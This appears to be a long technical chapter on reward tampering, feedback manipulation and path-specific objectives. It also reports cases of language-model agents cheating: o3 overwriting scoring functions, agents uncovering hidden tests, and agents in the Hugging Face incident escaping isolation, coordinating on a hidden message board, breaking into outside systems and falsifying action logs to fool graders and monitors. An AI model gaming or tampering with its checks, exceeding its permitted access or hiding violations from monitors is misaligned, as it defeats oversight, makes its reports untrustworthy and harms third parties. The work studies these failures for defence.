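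Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also have an incentive to preserve the user's ability to make updates, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. An agent that ignores future changes to its objective is only weakly corrigible. For example, if its current reward function rewards every diamond, it might start a diamond-making machine that nobody can switch off, even if it could predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds. The designer could add a penalty for such actions to the reward function, but whether anyone can do this reliably for complex environments is an open question.

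The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the agent's code before deciding whether to trade with it, changing its reward function could get it a better deal. Even an agent that scores outcomes by its current reward function would then have a reason to change that function.

### Influencing the feedback

Designers can reduce reward gaming by letting a user correct the reward function while the agent learns. When the robot starts carrying the same diamond in and out, the owner gives it a low rating, and the reward function changes to discourage this. But the agent's reward now depends on the owner's ratings, which the agent may be able to influence. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect could ask its owner a leading question about the benefits of rocks. A program that runs a city according to votes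 on a website could cast the votes itself.

In a numerical example from Everitt and Hutter, the owner prefers diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. An attempt to find a diamond succeeds 25 per cent of the time, while an attempt to find a rock always succeeds. The agent can also spend an action asking a fool, who always says that the owner prefers rocks. The agent earns 1 point for an object that matches the latest feedback.

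Two attempts at a diamond are worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. An agent that scores its plans by the feedback it already has gives that plan 0 points, because a rock doesn't match what the expert said.

Whether the agent anticipates changes matters even more here than it did for a fixed reward function. In another version of the gridworld, the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it their feedback. An agent that anticipates changes runs from both. It adopts the view of whichever one catches it first, and from then on runs only from the other. The incentive to preserve an objective, which looked useful against accidents, here makes the agent keep whatever it happened to learn first, even if it came from the fool.

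An agent that ignores future changes won't run away or look for the expert. It wanders until it reaches a source of good or bad feedback. Everitt and Hutter note that in their gridworld it will usually end up with the right objective, because a random walk is much more likely to reach the expert. Outside the gridworld, the designer would have to make sure that good feedback is easier to come across than bad feedback.

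### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

If the agent's reward depended on what the owner actually prefers, and feedback were only evidence of those preferences, the agent would have a reason to seek informative feedback. In the diagram, the owner's preferences are a hidden variable with an arrow into the reward, which replaces the arrow from feedback. Feedback can then raise the agent's expected reward only by informing its later actions.

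The agent infers the hidden preferences with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. On average, such an update leaves a probability where it began:

E[P(preferences | future evidence)] = P(preferences), under every policy.

An agent therefore can't plan to make itself believe that the owner likes rocks. If it knows that the fool says "rock" whatever the owner prefers, it learns nothing by asking the fool. Asking the expert is useful, so the agent has an incentive to keep the expert available and to repair a broken line of communication. One version of this idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2016.

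The weak point is the model of how feedback relates to preferences. The agent cannot learn this model from experience because it never observes the preferences, so the designer has to specify it. That includes specifying how likely each answer is after the agent has manipulated the person giving it. Suppose the designer wrongly tells the agent that the expert and the fool are each right 90 per cent of the time. After hearing "diamond" from one and "rock" from the other, an agent that began undecided would again consider the two preferences equally likely. With one action left, trying for a rock would be worth 0.5 and trying for a diamond 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The agent would therefore collect a rock, which is the wrong object, even though it has no incentive to tamper with the feedback.

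Everitt and Hutter suggest letting the designer revise this model later and making the agent ignore possible revisions when it plans, so that it has no reason to resist them. This brings back part of the earlier design, because the agent again plans with a false picture of the future, this time about the component that is hardest to get right.

#### Asking what the feedback would have been

A related design uses the feedback that the agent would have received under a policy known to be safe. The agent observes what happens under its actual policy, infers what it can about the owner, and estimates what the expert or the fool would have told it under the safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy never goes near the fool, so this hypothetical feedback comes only from the expert, and a simple reward function can use it without correcting for manipulation. The designer has less to specify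 about how to handle manipulated feedback, but the agent needs a causal model good enough to answer "what if" questions.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence what that function is. If the instruction refers to the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the instruction refers to the one that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note won't affect its objective.

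### Riggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a learning process can be safe from manipulation. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's experience matters only as evidence of those facts. With μ for a possible environment and R for a reward function, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

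P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history), summed over environments μ.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, it is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. However, the child's choice of parent can still influence the result when the parents disagree.

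Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a gridworld and trained agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square away and the mother two squares in the other direction. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks someone. The comparison agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked, which counts as the correct objective.

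| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best plan | Score by its own objective | Score by the correct objective | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
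| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top two rows, the agent's actions don't help it learn anything. In the first, it already knows what the mother will say but makes the trip anyway, because only her spoken answer changes its objective. In the second, it avoids asking a question because it knows the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career.

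Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse by every objective it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by one point in either career. The child in the first example would still ask her, because the child would get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to choose such an option.

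Even when a learning process is unriggable, an agent can have an incentive to tamper with its objective. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the objectives so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps, which makes the process unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

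*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how to translate this framework into Everitt and Hutter's diagrams. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggests that an unriggable process resembles one in which the data have no average effect on the reward function, and an uninfluenceable process resembles one in which they have no effect in any individual case. Kusner and colleagues drew a similar distinction about fairness when they rejected a rule that considered only average decisions.

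The difference narrows if the designer can redefine the possible environments and reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart mixes the two objectives in odd ways. If both parents would say "banker", for example, the reward function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would also make it lose on purpose. A designer therefore has to check both what the reward function depends on and whether the agent can influence it.

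Protecting the reward mechanism also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Everitt and Hutter's agent, by contrast, has an incentive to keep its user able to give feedback. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of correction. The agent can use feedback that the designer planned for as evidence about a hidden preference, but a change to the rule for interpreting that feedback does not count as evidence within the model. A designer who has made a mistake will need to make that kind of change.

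### Deceiving the reward function's sensors

An agent can also feed the reward function false input without changing the function or the feedback. In another version of rocks and diamonds, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows the agent's tile and the eight around it. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped in front of the lens. The agent can cover the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. If six of the nine visible tiles were in the goal area, it would earn 6 points per step without moving a real diamond.

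The pictures also block the agent's own view, so it would do best to memorise the route before putting them up. An agent that needs its camera for other things has slightly less incentive to cover it. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could fool that camera completely and still see where it was going.

As a solution, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function score the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of the camera's output. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram of the world as the agent models it, an arrow from state to reward replaces the arrow from observation to reward. When the agent considers taping up pictures, its model predicts a goal area with no diamonds in it, so the plan scores 0. Observations still help the agent find real diamonds, so it has an incentive to keep the lens clear.

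This solution requires the reward function to find the part of the agent's model that represents diamonds, and people may not be able to understand the model. The model may also not clearly distinguish a diamond from a picture of one, and how it represents either could change as the agent learns. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the reward function on the model with continuing human feedback. That could keep the reward function matched to the model, but it would also reopen the feedback path, so the designer would still need one of the earlier solutions.

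The agent must also score future states by what its current model predicts, not by what it will believe later. Otherwise it could gain by corrupting its memory or beliefs so that it later believes there are diamonds everywhere. This is the same approach as scoring future states by the current reward function, applied to beliefs.

In a later summary, Everitt and colleagues compare the drawbacks of these designs. Current-RF optimisation and model-based rewards both tie the objective to something the agent already has at an earlier step, so the agent may be time-inconsistent and has no incentive to learn a better objective. Uninfluenceable reward learning avoids both problems but requires the agent to infer a variable it never observes. Which drawbacks are easier to accept probably depends on the application, and a designer may be able to combine the methods.

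### Physical isolation

An obvious approach is to put the reward mechanism out of the agent's reach, for example by encrypting the reward program or running it on a separate computer. In a diagram, perfect isolation removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the mechanism. Everitt and Hutter don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

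In the ten-step example, an agent restrained only by isolation would still gain 14 points by tampering (24 instead of 10), so the designer's job gets harder as the agent gets better at finding weaknesses. The designer has to block every route, including those nobody has thought of. Under current-RF optimisation, the agent would lose 34 points by its own scoring if it tampered (−24 instead of 10). A more capable agent is then less likely to tamper deliberately, because it predicts the loss more accurately.

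That argument assumes that training produces an agent that pursues the modified objective. An agent that had instead learned to pursue observed reward would still gain from tampering, and the diagram of the intended design would not show this. The modified objective also has to be right, because a more capable agent will be better at exploiting a mistake in its current reward function, or in the designer's model of how people give feedback, without any tampering.

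Isolation depends less than the current-RF design on what the agent has learned to pursue. It also helps protect the reward function from accidents and attackers, which an agent that ignores changes to its objective won't do. Moving the two tiles behind a wall would stop such an agent from stepping on them by mistake, and the wall would not have to withstand an agent trying to get through it.

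## What trained agents do when the grader is within reach

Language models now do much of their work by writing and running code, often on the same computers as the programs that score them. Such a task admits an instrumental control incentive on the scoring program, as the robot's task in the previous section did on its reward process. Only experiments can show whether trained models act on this incentive. Researchers usually call both gaming and tampering "reward hacking".

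### Training that leads up to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks they could exploit in increasingly serious ways. The series began with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and ended with access to the code that computed the model's own reward. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that had learned to exploit small flaws would go on to tamper with that code. Models occasionally did, in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, according to AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout).

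A policy that maximised reward would have edited the code every time. The diagram of this task shows the right route, but it is a very poor guide to how often the model took it. The researchers also designed the series to elicit the behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### Cheating on software tasks

By June 2025, models were interfering with scoring code without any such preparation. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, describes several commercial models cheating on tasks in software development and AI research. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3.

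In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time. In another task, o3 redefined what it means for two values to be equal, so that any answer matched the correct one. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. Taking the stored answer is gaming, but the other actions are tampering because they alter the process that produces the score.

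METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, and METR suspects that this gave it the idea of bypassing the function and made doing so easier. If so, an information channel made a control channel easier to exploit. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

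The true rates may be higher. METR searched for suspiciously high scores and also had another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, they found five real cases in total, but only two were found by both.

Human testers provide a rough control. They had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did so.

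In the first example, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the cheating. METR's tests also give the model no reward for a high score. METR therefore treats the cheating as behaviour that training rewarded and that carried over to similar tasks. In one task, o3 often tried to read the answers to programming problems from files, although the task supplied none. A diagram of that task would not include this route to the answers, so the habit must have come from outside the task.

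### When cheating obscures ability

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

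| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report, though METR says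 they did not change its conclusions.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Value-of-information analysis can identify the risk of this kind of unplanned access. Both cases are gaming because the scoring process stayed intact.

Government testers have found the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to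 The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model can appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also found agents using their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for more cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

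In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company had not planned to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role.

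In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents refused and called the attack unethical in their reasoning, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the board at its height took part.

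Impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. An agent with an impossible task can score only by cheating. The agents also rarely gave up, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings from public information. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used any weakness other than the specified one. After reading the benchmark's paper, they also expected the scorer to check the record of their actions, so much of their joint work went into making a false solution look genuine. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack grew out of this work, and that its main purpose was to find out how the scorer operated. The agents hoped Hugging Face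 held records of other runs that would show this. Stealing answers mattered less, since many agents already had theirs.

OpenAI's scorer did not perform the check the agents were trying to defeat. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the string it already had, so the attack could not raise its score. A diagram of the real evaluation would have shown no gain from falsifying the record, but the agents believed there was one. Ward and colleagues define intention by an agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, and here those beliefs predict the behaviour much better than the actual scoring code does. A designer would have needed a second diagram, showing the scorer that an agent was likely to infer from the instructions and the paper.

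In this incident, working out the string from public information was gaming. Falsifying the record of actions was attempted tampering, because it would have altered the input to the reward if the scorer had read that record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately read. The two statements may refer to different logs.

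OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and received a high reward, which reinforced the method. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and says this may have led to the later behaviour. The evidence is a correlation from OpenAI's own data, and the outside investigators did not study the training.

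The account of the agents' motives also needs some caution, and is less firm than the counts of agents and messages. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it misled them.

### Whether training produces systems that seek reward

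Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether a trained system will pursue something just because it would earn reward. In the training Turner discusses, a network tries actions, and the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the well-rewarded ones. Reward changes the network from outside, so the network does not have to represent reward, let alone value it above other things. Turner compares this with people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

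Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent that learned to eat pizza because doing so brought reward would qualify only if it preferred the reward to the pizza. A later note restricts the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. The essay therefore does not cover the planning agents that Everitt and Hutter analyse, which score imagined futures.

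If Turner is right, incentive analysis can correctly describe the best policy and still mislead a designer about the policy that training produces. Training strengthens only behavior that the system tries, so an agent that never tries tampering will not learn to do it, even if tampering would bring more reward.

In a later reply to critics, Turner argues that reward hacking by language models does not refute his claim that training need not produce agents that seek reward. He says that nearly all of it is "specification gaming", or unintended solutions that score well, and cites the rarity of tampering in Denison's experiment. This seems too strong for o3, which rewrote scoring functions. But o3 could have learned to overwrite a scorer as one more way of passing tests, so the behavior does not show that it seeks reward. Turner considers even written reasoning that mentions reward ambiguous.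 The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, seeking reward as a means to some other end, or seeking it for its own sake.

Turner has also given up his earlier argument that a system would need to start seeking reward early in training, before it could know that reward existed. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

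*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers, then measured whose preferences the models followed. Versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training often followed the grader's preferences on coding and alignment tasks. Apollo Research, which carried out the work with OpenAI, reports that this tendency increased as training went on.

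The test resembles the one for a response incentive, with the experimenter changing the model's belief about the grader. A fixed habit of exploiting tests would not change with that belief, so the result is evidence that training can produce something more flexible. The result does not refute Turner's published prediction, which would fail only if a system preferred reward to task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 versions had not yet received safety training, so the result may not apply to the model that people used.

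Reward seeking and a stock of learned tricks each leave some of the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident hard to explain. Many agents kept attacking for days after obtaining the right string because they had concluded, from reasoning about the grader, that the string was not enough. They also invented new strategies for a scorer they had never encountered. Reward seeking explains this more easily than learned tricks do. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which seems odd for a system that seeks its own reward. Many of these agents believed their own score was already lost or had little computing budget left, and one dropped such an experiment because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

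Turner's side can point to OpenAI's statement that the research model had trained while agents were using an earlier message board. Looking for such a board may therefore have been a learned habit. The incident also could not have settled the dispute under Turner's definition, because agents with impossible tasks never had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward.

The most plausible reading, which lies between the two positions, is that training strengthens reasoning about the grader because it helps in many different tasks, and the model then applies that reasoning to graders it has not seen. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that a designer who looks only for systems that care about reward itself will overlook similar motives that are at least as likely. For incentive analysis, the practical question is how far behaviour adapts. Removing one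 exploit may be enough against a fixed habit, but a system that adapts to the grader will look for another, and its false beliefs about the grader can be as dangerous as true ones.

### Countermeasures and their side effects

#### Changing the instructions

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model not to cheat. METR tried four additions to the instructions for one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling it to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to detect a small improvement, but they show that none of the additions reliably stopped o3 from planning to cheat on that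 task.

OpenAI reports a much larger effect. After the July incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for its public products. The company describes these experiments as preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the software together, so the prompt alone may not explain the drop. The two tests also measured different behaviors, since a model could stop attacking other people's computers and still look for a way round the scorer.

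An instruction can also give agents a reason to hide what they do. The ExploitGym agents broke the rule against using other routes, then spent much of their effort hiding the violation.

#### Closing the exploit

METR recommends repairing the scoring function when a monitor finds a hack, since this removes the reward for that hack without rewarding concealment. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. But neither has published a controlled comparison of models trained with and without such repairs, so the long-term effect is unclear.

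The July incident shows how short-lived a repair can be. Early that month, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted from a clean copy, which also erased the agents' first message board. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate through the same service. The repair had left the incentive in place, which is the weakness Everitt and Hutter expected isolation to have.

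Fixing the tasks may reduce cheating more than fixing the barriers around them. Most of the discussion on the agents' board was about tasks that no model had solved, so giving the agents an acceptable way to stop would remove much of the reason to cheat. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it has not yet reported how well they work.

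#### Penalising detected hacks

A developer can also have a monitor look for hacks during training and subtract reward when it finds one. In a diagram, this adds a path from the model's action through the monitor's verdict to the model's reward, which creates an instrumental control incentive on the verdict. The penalty reduces the reward for obvious cheating, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns full reward.

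METR cites OpenAI experiments in which training of this kind sometimes led models to cheat in subtler ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR warns that a model could generalize from this training and learn to leave all its misaligned reasoning out of what it writes. In its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considers it partly reassuring that the model cheated openly, and credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning. A sharp drop in cheating would have worried METR more, because it could mean that the model had learned to evade detection.

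#### Changing what the model learns from a hack

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a model that learned to hack its reward in the company's own training environments went on to misbehave more widely. This effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general, is usually called "emergent misalignment". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that misalignment scores rose when models began to hack, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

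Inoculation prompting is meant to reduce this wider damage without stopping the hacking itself. During training, the prompt describes hacking as acceptable so that the model does not learn it as disobedience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to hack under such prompts had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on invented documents that taught it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief far more often than before, even under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favourably, but the belief did not protect it from wider misalignment. This failure matters for interpreting the work of Højmark and colleagues, who used the same kind of training to change beliefs about graders. The change in behaviour they found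 is informative, but if they had found none, the documents might have changed only what the model said.

Inoculation may also conceal some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, features of a situation that bring the behaviour back. A model could then pass a test with ordinary prompts and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training prompts.

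## Changing the objective so that a causal path no longer pays

A recommender has to show people posts, and posts influence opinions, so its designer cannot remove that influence. The designer can instead change the score so that it excludes anything the recommender gains by influencing users' opinions. Current-reward-function optimisation already does this for one variable, the reward function. The agent scores the future with the reward function it has now, so it can still edit that function but gains nothing by doing so.

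### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are a typical example. To reward a system for giving users the right beliefs, a designer would first have to decide which beliefs are right.

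A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. Ranking the possible states may be unethical, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The reward may be impossible to enforce, because an agent that has rewritten its reward function may no longer receive the penalty for doing so. The reward may be illegal, as when a trading system is rewarded for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others.

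### The path-specific objective

The test for an instrumental control incentive asks how much utility the system would get if a variable took the value it would have had under a different decision. A path-specific objective trains the system to maximise that quantity. With Z for the delicate variable and d₀ for a default decision, the system picks the decision that maximises

E[U(Z(D=d₀))].

The actual decision affects utility through every path that does not pass through Z, while Z follows the course it would have taken under the default. Because the decision cannot change utility through Z, the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

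The designer has to supply the course that Z would have taken, which Farquhar and colleagues call its natural distribution. They suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Value used for Z | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What Z would become if a policy the designer trusts made the decisions | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| Rule for natural change | What a fixed rule predicts from the present state | The designer knows how Z tends to change by itself |
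| Fixed state | The value Z has now, or had at the start | The designer can record Z and expects it to change little |

The baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns. If the designer used the value that Z actually takes, the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

Experiments alone cannot measure a path-specific effect in a task with several steps. Suppose a recommendation makes someone spend longer on an app, and the extra time affects both later clicks and the person's opinions. The objective should count the effect on clicks but not the effect through opinions. Separating these effects would require the time spent to take two values at once, one for each path. A designer can do this in a simulator but has to approximate it with real users.

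### Barging

An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water, which gives no reward in itself but clears the path.

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10 points. If the designer penalised the harm by 11 points, the total would be −1, which would be enough to stop the agent in this example. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody knows what to penalise or by how much.

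Now suppose we score each plan with the person fixed at their current position. The plan to barge and then take the short way scores 0, because the person is still on the path in the scoring model. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1, with or without the penalty.

But the agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the person's present position becomes "in the river", and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the clear path, for an average of 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. However, the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

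### A recommender scored by the original user

Everitt and colleagues proposed giving the recommender a path-specific objective with a fixed state. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts how often the user would click, and the recommender is scored on the predicted clicks instead of the real ones. The designer freezes the model, so changing the user's opinions does not change the score.

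In the earlier example, a calm user would click on political posts with probability 0.3 and on apolitical ones with probability 0.5, so the redesigned recommender shows apolitical posts. Leaving opinions alone lowers the real click rate from 0.8 to 0.5.

The same change makes a recommender less likely to give up clicks now in order to shape a user's future tastes. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), imagines a site that shows a user five links, one after another, and loses the user as soon as they ignore one. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading one panda post they will click on every later one.

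| Five links about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.0 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks turns its users into panda enthusiasts. The redesigned one shows cats.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose calm users clicked on political posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The redesigned recommender would compare 0.6 with 0.5, show political posts and polarise its users as much as the original design did. It would have no incentive to polarise them, and would choose the same posts even if they had no effect on opinion.

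Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate variable to be stable as well, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, making people type a confirmation before they delete their files prevents accidents but won't stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit systems that can withstand accidental harm but not deliberate attacks.

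One example of harm is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward-function code that is kept isolated, and for political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. They point out that earlier proposals of this type made the same assumption without acknowledging it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects as well as variables the system uses as a means. A designer who doubts that a variable is stable would need to check for impact incentives too.

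#### When the data cannot separate the paths

Armstrong and Gorman themselves warn that the redesigned system may still manipulate people because it has learned the wrong model. Their example, based on a patent, is a mobile game in which an algorithm picks opponents for new players to get them to buy expensive items. A new player who loses to an expert with a flashy mace learns how to fight with a mace but also comes to overrate maces. The redesigned algorithm is supposed to predict what the player would buy with the new knowledge but the old opinion of maces.

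No such player appears in the data, because everyone who sees the mace in action changes in both respects. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well. Players may buy maces because they overrate them, or because they know how to use them. If the algorithm learns the second explanation, it will predict mace sales even with the player's opinion held fixed, and it will pick the same opponent as before. A larger dataset might contain a few players who learned to use the mace without overrating it. But they would be unusual, perhaps artists who bought the mace for its looks, and the algorithm's treatment of everyone would depend on them.

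The click rates above have the same weakness. Political posts polarise every user who sees them, so no user sees them and stays calm, and the figure of 0.3 never appears in the data. A model that attributed all the clicks to the posts themselves would estimate 0.8, and the redesigned recommender would show political posts again.

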